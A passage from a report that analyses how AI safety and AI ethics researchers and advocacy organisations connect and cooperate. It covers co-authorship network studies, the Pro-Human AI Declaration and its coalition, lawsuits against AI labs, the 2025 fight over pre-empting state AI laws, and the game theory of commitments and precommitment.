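In the last row, one institute joins because two ethics groups have. The institute with a single direct tie then sees that an ethics group and its fellow institute have joined, so it joins too, and the remaining institute joins because the other two have. One tie is enough to pass on news, however many people there are to tell, but if each institute needs to see *a* others join, the narrowest bridge that will work has *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, which is three when *a* is 2, six when it is 3 and ten when it is 4.

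This result assumes that nobody ever acts early, which *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) questions. Suppose each institute with only one contact that has made the promise still has a 10 per cent chance of joining in any month. With a single centre, the chance that at least one of the three joins is 27 per cent in the first month and 98 per cent within a year. The other two then have two contacts that have made the promise, the centre and that institute, so they join as well. One broker would probably succeed eventually, unless the institutes' boards had a firm rule against joining early or the decision was urgent.

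Centola said in Undark's *Spread of Behavior Five Questions for Damon Centola* that activism from Freedom Summer to the Arab Spring had depended on strong ties, and that activists kept finding ways to build wide bridges between groups or chapters. But these are all famous movements, so the selection bias Siegel warned about applies too.

### What safety and ethics researchers disagree about

Many ethics researchers think speculation about future catastrophe diverts attention, talent and money from people AI is already harming, often members of marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) adds that talk of existential risk can benefit companies commercially.

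Safety researchers often start from philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that machines far more intelligent than people could produce extremely good or extremely bad outcomes, so work on controlling them has to begin before they exist, because it could be too late once there is clear evidence of harm. Roytburg and Miller also describe what they call the scoping argument, a complaint from engineers that demands for justice or inclusivity may be right but are too vague for an engineer to know what to change in a model.

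The distraction argument is more convincing for things in fixed supply, such as a legislator's time, than for donations. A donor who gives to AI safety out of fear of human extinction might otherwise give nothing to research on bias. The scoping argument leaves out much of what ethics researchers do, such as developing tests for bias and standard documents that describe a model and its training data. Neither reply settles how much weight to give present harm against harm that may never happen.

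The dispute is much less prominent in research papers than in public debate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. They used a language model to judge how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 set the fields' concerns side by side without discussing the other field's positions much, 59 tried to connect them critically, and 32 were confrontational, of which 26 were ethics papers and 6 were safety papers.

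Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute. Their method cannot identify a refusal, because it also counts papers whose subject gave the researchers no reason to mention the other field. They checked the model's scores on 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own judgements, so the final agreement figure is weaker evidence than one from an independent check.

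In the papers that did engage with the other field, researchers from both sides doubted that standard tests measure what they are supposed to. Those who wrote about competition between developers largely agreed that it undermines safety precautions. They disagreed mainly about whether developers and governments could make credible promises to cooperate.

### Co-authorship across the divide

Roytburg and Miller examined whether the two communities work together. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and narrowed these down to 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics by 20,690 authors. Their author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection and links any two who had written a paper together.

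Roytburg and Miller classified papers by counting matches with 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias". A paper that matches three safety terms and one ethics term is 75 per cent safety. Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed in this way. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, and by this measure 51 per cent of authors in the network were mixed.

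The paper's main result is a homophily of 83.1 per cent, meaning that this share of collaborations was between authors in the same field. It describes these authors as working exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But if an author with only safety papers and one with only ethics papers wrote a paper together, at least one of them would then have papers in both fields. Collaborations between authors who work exclusively in one field therefore could not cross the divide, yet about 17 per cent of the collaborations did. The calculation seems to place authors with papers in both fields in whichever field they lean towards.

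On that reading, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within a field if authors had chosen partners without regard to field, so 83 per cent is still a clear preference. However, the method produces some of this similarity. It gives every co-author of a paper the same score for that paper, so two people with only two papers each, both written together, will always fall in the same field.

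Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest routes through the network between safety and ethics authors to find out how much the two fields depend on brokers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of those routes, and the best-connected 5 per cent on 88.1 per cent. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of bridging to 5 per cent of papers, but their detailed results are for authors.

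They compared these figures with two null models, randomised versions of the network that show what could happen by chance. The first keeps every collaboration but shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second keeps each author's number of co-authors but randomises who worked with whom.

| Share of safety–ethics routes through leading authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
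|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5 per cent | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5 per cent, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5 per cent, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

If the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the top 5 per cent are still on 86.4 per cent of the routes. The difference of 1.7 points is statistically significant but small, so almost any two groups of authors in this network would depend on the same well-connected people. The concentration comes mostly from how AI researchers collaborate and has little to do with the dispute between safety and ethics.

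Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to test whether the links between the fields were fragile. After they removed 100, the share of routes through the original top 1 per cent fell from 58 per cent to zero. But the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, so none of them were left after the removal. The share is also zero in both null models.

Roytburg and Miller's figures for the top 5 per cent contradict their claim that the links decline far faster than in the null models. After the removal of 200 authors, the share falls by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. The shares also don't show how many safety and ethics researchers lost every route to one another, which would be a more direct measure of fragility.

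There is better evidence that prominent authors help connect the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent, and when they removed 400, it rose to 90.7 per cent.

They also counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other in five steps or fewer. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent could, compared with 21.5 per cent expected if the field labels were shuffled. But only 15 per cent of pairs within ethics could, against 23.6 per cent within safety, so ethics researchers were less closely connected to one another than to safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between the cross-field figure and the average within the fields shrank to one percentage point and was no longer significant. A campaigner trying to reach ethics researchers would find them spread across several loosely connected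 groups.

All these results depend on the keyword lists. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety terms, so a study of racial bias whose authors mention validating their results can be classified as a mixed paper. "Hate speech" and "copyright" count as ethics terms, even though someone who builds a hate-speech filter may have no opinion on the dispute. In a trial on papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 41 per cent for the safety terms and 56 per cent for the ethics terms.

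Because of these errors, Roytburg and Miller had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Its decisions matched one human checker's in 109 of 120 cases and another's in 113. That is good evidence that the papers belong in the collection, but not that the keywords put each one in the right field. They acknowledge that different categories could produce different figures. They also left out journals and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). This probably affects coverage of safety research more than ethics research, because safety researchers often publish new work as preprints or blog posts.

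### Co-authorship within AI safety

In 2026 Anna Thieser and another doctoral student at Columbia University mapped only AI safety research. They hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 to represent the work people in the field consider essential. They began with landmark papers, followed online discussions and searched for prominent researchers, then compared their selection with four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

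Over 95 per cent of these people were in a single component, a part of the network in which chains of co-authors connect everyone. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the papers average more than nine authors each, and one paper with 40 authors connects all 40 at once. Thieser and a co-author gave less weight to ties from papers with many authors, but a weak tie can still join two parts of a network into one component.

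Universities held the most central positions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower in centrality, which suggests that their researchers mostly write with colleagues at their own company. This pattern may reflect AI research in general more than safety research in particular. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academics and company researchers across AI write together far less often than they would if co-authors were chosen at random.

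Fewer than 10 per cent of authors in this network had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 per cent of the brokers, the people most often on the shortest paths between other authors. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Part of the pattern may reflect how much people publish, because someone with a single paper has had little opportunity to list two affiliations or gain many co-authors.

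Thieser and the co-author asked for criticism of their selection and received a lot. Some commenters thought 200 papers were far too few. One pointed out that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including similar fellowships would bring the total to between 400 and 500. These fellowships borrow mentors from universities and labs, so leaving them out could make universities look more central than they are. Another commenter objected that the selection reflected the tastes of a few online communities and reading lists, and suggested studying citations as well.

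The two students agreed that they should repeat the analysis on a larger collection of papers. They also agreed that universities might appear central only because of how fellows and mentors list their affiliations, and promised to check this. They defended choosing papers by hand because they feared that keywords would distort a field with such varied participants, which is reasonable given the error rates above. They had decided against using citations because researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to criticise them, while co-authors have clearly worked together. They also wanted to compare AI safety with another field. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether AI safety's reliance on people who change employers is unusual.

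Thieser's finding that the field is almost entirely connected and Roytburg and Miller's finding that it is divided can both be true, because the two studies covered different fields and measured different links. Roytburg and Miller looked at whether authors crossed between safety and ethics. Thieser included only safety and asked whether authors crossed from one kind of employer to another. A safety researcher at a university can write papers with people at three labs without ever writing one with someone who studies discrimination.

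The choice of papers also affects how well connected safety researchers appear. In Roytburg and Miller's network, only 40 per cent of pairs of safety authors were connected within seven steps. Thieser's study allowed chains of any length and selected papers that people in one community already recognised as theirs. Keyword searches, by contrast, include anyone who writes about subjects such as explainability, even people who don't consider themselves safety researchers.

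### From co-authors to political allies

Roytburg and Miller believe that the split between the fields carries over into policy, and that each community gives governments an incomplete account of what it means for AI to be aligned with human values. Neither study tested whether researchers who do not write together also do not campaign together.

Besides co-authoring papers, researchers can get to know each other at conferences. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds one for both communities, although Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, most recruited through that conference, and interviewed 17. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than other respondents did. People who attend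 a joint conference are probably more open to other disciplines than most of their colleagues, so the gap in the wider field may be larger than in this sample.

A lack of personal ties could still reduce trust, as Granovetter suspected it had in the West End. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the safety community was close-knit, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had an outsized influence on policy. An ethics researcher may find it hard to be heard there if nobody in the community can vouch for them.

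But political allies need to agree on much less than co-authors do. Writing a paper together takes months and requires a common method, while two researchers can sign the same letter in an afternoon if they agree on its one demand. Political opponents sometimes campaign for the same law without settling their other disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that safety and ethics groups could likewise form broad coalitions despite their deeper disagreements, though they give no example. Roytburg and Miller see common ground in the broad support for the 2023 call for a pause, but they do not report how many of its supporters came from the ethics community.

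Co-authors may not be allies either. An academic who writes papers with Anthropic's staff may want much stricter regulation of Anthropic, and the staff may not be free to say what they want. Many people who would build a political alliance, such as union officials and campaign managers, publish no research and appear in neither network.

A better test would match authors with the signatories of public statements. If researchers a few steps apart in the co-authorship network signed the same statements more often than equally senior researchers who were further apart, co-authorship would be a useful guide to political alliances. The comparison would also have to account for friends who sign together because they already held the same views.

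Until someone does this, the worked example suggests that the answer depends on what members of an alliance are expected to do. A few brokers could tell both communities about a proposed statement, and researchers who already agree with it need little persuasion to sign. If the proposal is to refuse money from labs, a safety institute may want to hear from several ethics groups it knows well, and the small number of close working relationships would be an obstacle. It would be an even more direct obstacle to the common test that Roytburg and Miller propose, which would check both whether a model resists misuse and whether it treats different groups fairly, because researchers from the two fields would have to design that test together.

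## Coalitions of organisations that disagree on much else

Organisations need to agree on less to campaign together than to write a paper together. In several American campaigns on AI since 2025, teachers' unions, evangelical leaders, consumer groups and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, have taken the same side against the largest AI companies, though they oppose one another on many other questions. How much they can do together depends on what each will contribute and whether their supporters come to see themselves as one group.

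### Coalition or movement

In later work on civic associations in Glasgow and Bristol, Mario Diani classified collective action by how densely organisations exchange resources, such as money, staff time and contacts, and how far they share an identity beyond the campaign at hand. Together, these two factors give four modes of coordination.

| | Strong shared identity | Weak shared identity |
|---|---|---|
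| **Dense exchange of resources** | Social movement | Coalition |
| **Sparse exchange of resources** | Subculture or community | Separate organisations |

In this scheme, organisations exchange a great deal in both coalitions and movements, which differ only in the strength of their shared identity. People in a subculture feel that they belong together and go to the same events, but their organisations seldom pool anything. Separate organisations may agree on an issue and even sign the same letter, but each spends its money on its own programme.

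### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles (34 according to a news agency report in *Dawn*). The signatories reject what they call a race to replace people with machines. They repeat the call in the institute's October 2025 statement for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. They also want off-switches for powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

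The list of signatories has grown to 908 people and 313 organisations. The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Individual signatories include Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

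The institute drafted the text with participants at several workshops, and they met in New Orleans in late January to ratify it. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays a report by The Verge, about 90 people came and did not know who else would be there until they arrived. This secrecy may have helped bring the two sides together. In the threshold models, each new participant makes others more willing to join, but here a new participant could also put others off. A progressive organiser might have stayed at home on learning that the institute had invited Bannon's allies, and some of Bannon's allies might have stayed away if they had known progressives were coming.

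The organisers also kept the AI industry out, although technology executives had attended the institute's 2017 conference on AI. Even so, the signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later took charge of Microsoft's AI division.

### More signatures, less agreement

The more demands a text contains, the fewer organisations are likely to sign it. Suppose each of 400 organisations has a 90 per cent chance of accepting any given clause, whatever it thinks of the rest, and signs only if it accepts every clause. About 360 would sign a text with one clause, 139 a text with ten, and 12 a text with 33.

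The Declaration did far better than that, partly because signing it commits signatories to little. In the Future of Life Institute's January version, they agree "with the spirit" of the principles. In the example, 231 organisations sign the 33-clause text if each will overlook up to three objections, and 383 sign if each will overlook up to six.

The example overstates the disadvantage of long texts, because organisations that accept one of these principles probably accept most of the others, and because a clause can attract signatories as well as repel them. One principle gives churches a reason to sign by protecting faith communities, and another gives unions a reason by calling for AI's economic benefits to be shared broadly.

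But a long list of supporters for the whole text is weak evidence that they support any one part. A legislator drafting criminal penalties for AI executives can't tell whether the teachers' union would back the bill or overlooked that clause. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which Hardin lists as a supporter, published a separate statement supporting "the spirit" of the principles and affirming their five headings. It also added eight demands of its own, including stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research and development.

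Polling on the principles also suggests that general statements attract more support than specific demands. Hardin reports that 83 per cent of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, a statement that does not specify who would control it or how. The Declaration's website reports 69 per cent support for prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe, which would stop particular companies from doing particular work.

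### What the signatories did next

Ekō, an online campaign group that backs the Declaration, set out to collect a million individual signatures to deliver to policymakers and company executives. In its appeal, *Pro Human Declaration*, Ekō accuses billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman of keeping AI unregulated for profit. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies had presented the same principles as a defence of the family against a "transhumanist project" that Silicon Valley and the federal government were pursuing together. Both could support the text partly because neither had to adopt the other's reasons.

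The Future of Life Institute was meanwhile spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bannon would appear at a "pro-human" event with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic.

In Diani's terms, most signatories still look like separate organisations that agree on a text, although the institute describes this as a movement. "Pro-human" could become an identity that people on the left and right share, but a better sign of that would be Ekō's supporters turning out for a campaign that Toscano's institute organised.

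### A coalition with staff

A smaller group of organisations has gone further and formed the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced on 15 September, the day of Bannon and Sanders's event. The coalition has a chief executive, an executive director and a steering committee of five organisations. Its members include Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, the foreign-policy think tank the Atlantic Council and the AI Whistleblowers Initiative.

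The coalition has five streams of work. It coordinates policy work at state, federal and international level, and tests which messages move people from concern to action. It is also designing safer and more open AI systems, building demand for such systems, and working with countries other than the US and China.

Four of the coalition's five steering organisations have links to the Declaration. The Future of Life Institute convened it and Project Liberty signed it. Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, a funder, also signed, as did Bengio, who founded the Quebec research institute Mila. The coalition therefore looks more like a core group from the Declaration taking on more work than an independent alliance.

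After 313 organisations have signed a declaration, each can wait for the others to do the lobbying. Paid policy coordinators reduce this problem because they will do some of the lobbying even if every member waits. However, members may lend their names to messages they had no part in writing. If the staff and the steering committee do nearly everything, the other members are closer to signatories than to coalition partners in Diani's sense.

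### Four plaintiffs

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, a consumer group that also signed the Declaration. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs want an immediate order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one.

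The case rests on a California law against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating state policies on safe AI development and on protecting computers from intrusion. Their evidence includes the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face and the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic's statement to financial regulators that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

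A lawsuit needs few members because one plaintiff with a valid claim can win as broad an order as a hundred could, but each member takes on a much heavier burden. Under this law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the four say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. The companies can demand evidence of that loss, so the plaintiffs may have to hand over internal records. In 2025, nonprofits that had only criticised OpenAI objected strongly when the company subpoenaed their internal records.

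If the plaintiffs won, a court order would also solve the assurance problem among the five defendants. It would stop them all at once, so no lab would have to trust its rivals to stop or make an agreement with them that might break antitrust law. But developers in China and American companies outside the case could carry on. Judges may also hesitate to use a business-practices law to freeze an entire industry.

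State governments have so far concentrated on OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was already dealing with the aftermath of the July breach. Its spokesperson said AI policy should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

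The nonprofits' suit could make other kinds of cooperation harder. Executives who sign a public statement about catastrophic risk now know that someone may quote it against them in court, so some may prefer to say less.

### The fight over state AI laws

The broadest American alliance on AI to date formed to stop a provision in a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2025. Lawyers call such a ban pre-emption, because federal law displaces state law. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies and slow the US down in its competition with China. In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz linked the ban to federal broadband funding. Several of the largest technology companies lobbied for the ban, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly argued against it.

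In a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Public Citizen called the Senate text a "Big Tech immunity bill". It warned that the ban would threaten state laws on child sexual abuse material, elections, consumer manipulation and discrimination at work. More than a hundred civil society organisations signed a joint letter, and Bannon campaigned against the ban among Trump's supporters. Forty state attorneys general, 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors also wrote to Congress.

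The ban's opponents included civil rights lawyers and Republican governors, but they did not have to know one another or build a single network, because most of the ties they relied on existed before anyone proposed the ban. The attorneys general wrote through their national association, the governors followed the lead of Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and Bannon had his own daily programme.

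The ties among the NGOs are harder to trace. According to *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project to chart who influences American AI policy, no public resource shows where these groups stand. Lists of signatories give some idea. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and dozens of other organisations backed a "People's AI Action Plan". They included Friends of the Earth, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, along with Ekō and the American Federation of Teachers, both of which later supported the Declaration. Organisations that keep signing together probably stay in touch, though they may just receive the same invitations.

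Cruz tried to divide the opposition in the last days of June. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and on copying people's voices. Child-safety campaigners objected rather than accept the exemption and leave the others to fight alone, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was bound to lose.

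Supporters of pre-emption tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. Public Citizen publicised a protest by state lawmakers from both parties on 2 December, and congressional leaders dropped the idea that month. Trump then signed an executive order that, according to The Tech Oversight Project, threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that regulate AI. The next day, the Lawyers' Committee (2025), a civil rights organisation, published a joint objection from leading civil rights groups. New York still enacted the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, before the end of December. The opponents kept pre-emption out of federal law that year but could not stop the president from pursuing part of it by executive order.

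Threats seem to unite organisations more easily than aims do. Low (2026), in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, cites research on earlier coalitions that found this. This is partly because opponents of a bill need to agree only that it is bad. Governors who wanted to protect their states' powers and NGOs that wanted much stricter AI laws could both oppose the ban without discussing what should replace it. Writing a federal law together would have required that discussion.

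### The industry's coalition

The companies on the other side were fewer and had more money. In November 2025 Public Citizen put Big Tech's political spending at $1.1 billion. Public Citizen is an opponent of the industry, and its figure should not be read as spending on AI laws alone.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections provided it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is at least twelve times the maximum budget of the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign.

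A few donors with much at stake can organise more easily than hundreds of NGOs, each with little to spend. Marwell and colleagues found that an organiser in this situation needs only a handful of large contributors. The donors also share a simple aim, to avoid strict state laws, and can leave the details to hired staff.

The industry isn't fully united, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The companies' lobbying also failed to save the 2025 ban. Republican senators had heard from governors and attorneys general in their own party, whose support at home may matter more to them than a donation. But one vote is weak evidence of how much money can achieve, and Leading the Future was founded only after the industry lost that vote.

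### One safety camp or several

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a shared identity has become a weakness for AI safety groups. New organisations in this small field copied whatever had worked before, and policymakers now tend to see the field as a single bloc, so one group's mistake damages the others' reputations. Leicht's example is SB 1047, a California bill on powerful AI models that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Some safety groups fought hard for it, and Leicht thinks most of the others suffered in the backlash.

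Leicht would like some safety groups to be openly Republican, others to ally themselves with unions, and others to do only neutral research. One organisation can't easily do all of this. If it adopts the language of workers who fear losing their jobs, it may alarm the security officials it also hopes to advise. Many safety groups now represent expert opinion, do policy research, lobby and address the public, which makes it easy for opponents to dismiss their experts as campaigners.

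With more variety among safety groups, one could take a political gamble without hurting the others if it failed. Each party would have advisers it regarded as its own. Specialised groups might also find donors outside AI safety, which would reduce the influence of the field's few main funders. Leicht insists that the differences must be real, and wants safety groups to air their disagreements in public.

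One argument for unity, which Leicht concedes, is that a close-knit field grew quickly when hardly anyone else took advanced AI seriously. Unity also makes it harder for an opponent to win over whichever group is easiest to satisfy, as Cruz tried to do with the exemptions in his compromise. A legislator who receives five incompatible bills from five safety groups may wait until the groups agree.

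The coalition's variety helped in the pre-emption fight, when the child-safety campaigners refused to settle. But opponents of the ban only had to keep opposing it for a few weeks. Negotiating a new law takes longer and gives each group more chances to accept a clause it likes in return for dropping one that matters to another group. Safety groups could probably work together despite their different politics and audiences if they first agreed on which parts of a bill none of them would trade away.

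### Recruiting environmental groups

Leicht's plan also depends on whether established movements want to take part. Low's study of environmental groups is one of the few on how such organisations take up AI. It draws on nine interviews with staff at organisations including Greenpeace International, Friends of the Earth and 350.org, and on eight reports and statements by these and other groups.

The early work came from small organisations that already combined environmental and digital issues, from campaign networks, and from national branches acting ahead of their international offices. The big traditional groups mostly did not lead it. Within the larger groups, the work often fell to someone in the technology team, and interviewees typically described themselves as "just the tech person". One interviewee's branch had about 150 staff, of whom only two or three spent any time on AI.

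Nearly all the organisations had written or were writing rules for their own use of AI, but hardly any had a settled public position on how governments should regulate it. A campaigner who wants an environmental group's support may therefore find its AI specialist quickly but still be far from reaching the people who choose its campaigns.

Some of Low's interviewees described threshold behaviour in terms close to Granovetter's. One said that environmental groups "move at the speed of other NGOs" and that a colleague wanted every new strategy to include a section on what other NGOs were doing. The same organisations value their independence, and some refuse on principle to have permanent allies.

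More than 130 organisations nevertheless signed a joint statement with 15 demands for the Paris AI summit, calling for AI to stay within environmental limits. Low found that the idea of justice connected the groups' concerns, because the harms of both data centres and digital surveillance often fall on poor communities. But many small organisations leave AI to a few early movers and endorse positions they had little part in writing. One interviewee thought this showed a lack of maturity in campaigning. It also means that many of the signatories may not have considered the statement closely.

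Low's sample is small and consists largely of people already working on AI, so the typical environmental group is probably less engaged with AI than those in the sample. The organisations came to AI through energy use, fossil fuels, disinformation and the power of large technology companies, and none was responding to an invitation from AI safety campaigners. One interviewee recalled meetings on AI and society that left little room for the environment. A safety group that asked these organisations to help prevent human extinction would be asking them to adopt a new cause. They would be more likely to support a demand that serves both sides, such as making labs disclose what they are building and how much energy it uses, though this would do less to make AI safe than many safety groups want.

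## What makes a shared safety commitment hold

People use the word "commitment" both for signing a statement and for making a promise, although the two fail in different ways and different people notice when they do. An environmental group that signs a statement on AI can ignore the subject afterwards without breaking its word, because it has not promised to do anything. A lab that promises not to release a dangerous model gives up some freedom to act, and its rivals have to judge whether it will keep the promise.

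### Four kinds of commitment

A statement of concern, such as the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that several lab heads signed in 2023, only expresses a belief. A unilateral promise commits an organisation to act in a certain way whatever others do. A conditional promise takes effect only if others act, and an enforceable rule lets an outsider impose a penalty.

| | Example | What a breach looks like | Who would notice |
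|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of concern | The 2023 statement on extinction risk | Conduct that doesn't fit the stated belief | Anyone, but they can allege only hypocrisy |
| Unilateral promise | OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research | The company does not do what it said | Mostly its own staff |
| Conditional promise | A lab says it will slow down if its rivals do | The rivals slow down and the lab does not | Rivals, if they can see what the lab is doing |
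| Enforceable rule | OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general | The company violates a written term | An authority that can demand records |

In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, accused the company of breaking the promise, and that Sam Altman later reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent for safety work. Outsiders would have needed OpenAI's internal records and an agreed definition of safety work to determine whether it had kept its promise.

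A conditional promise is harder to check than an unconditional one, because someone has to establish both whether the others met the condition and whether the promiser then acted. Conditions can also loosen a safeguard. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic allows for lowering its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. If several labs have such a clause, one lab's lapse can allow the next to lower its safeguards too, in a reverse of Granovetter's cascade.

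The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more power than campaigners when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained in return. It says the most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Directors' motives are hard to observe, but an attorney general can go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

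### Cheap talk and precommitment

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff and nobody can hold the sender to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender has no reason to lie. In the assurance game from the start of this report, a lab that doesn't intend to pay for safety gets 0 whether or not its rival pays, so it gains nothing by deceiving the rival. In the free-riding game, the same lab gets 2 instead of 0 if it tricks the rival into paying, so the rival should discount whatever it says.

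In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues tested whether non-binding messages help players coordinate. Pairs of players faced a choice in which the more rewarding option was also the riskier one. They reached the better outcome when both could send a message beforehand, but not reliably when only one could. Labs are a harder case, because a lab that carries on while its rival slows down would probably win some of the rival's customers. Even a lab that wants both to slow down therefore has a reason to exaggerate its own willingness to do so.

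Precommitment means making a promise impossible to break, or attaching a penalty to breaking it, in advance. Suppose each lab in the free-riding game deposits a bond, which it loses if it does not pay for safety. Without the bond, a lab gains 1 by not paying, whatever its rival does, so any bond above 1 makes paying the better choice. If only half of breaches are detected, the bond has to be above 2, and if only one in ten is detected, it has to be above 10. A larger penalty can make up for weak checking, but only up to the amount a lab can afford to lose.

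### When nobody knows where the danger lies

A penalty also requires agreement on what counts as going too far. Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and experiments on climate change suggest that uncertainty about where such a threshold lies can destroy cooperation.

In a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, groups of six students, with €40 each, knew they had to put a total of €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. If they fell short, they risked losing everything they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

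In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a game in which only some groups knew the danger point, the total contribution needed to avoid a loss. Each player in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each, and every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the danger point, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that it was 150 chips. Others knew only that it would be set at random between 100 and 200 after they had contributed. Players could announce pledges first, but the pledges weren't binding.

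Groups that knew the threshold nearly always avoided the loss. In groups that knew only the range it fell in, cooperation collapsed, and players gave much less than they had pledged.

The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150 chips, the players are in an assurance game. If everyone gives 15 chips, the group just reaches the threshold, and a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but causes each player to lose €15. Hiding the threshold turns this into a free-riding game. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Each player gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the chip's return. Holding back the chip therefore saves a player €1 and costs that player only €0.20, although giving it would be worth €2 to the ten players together.

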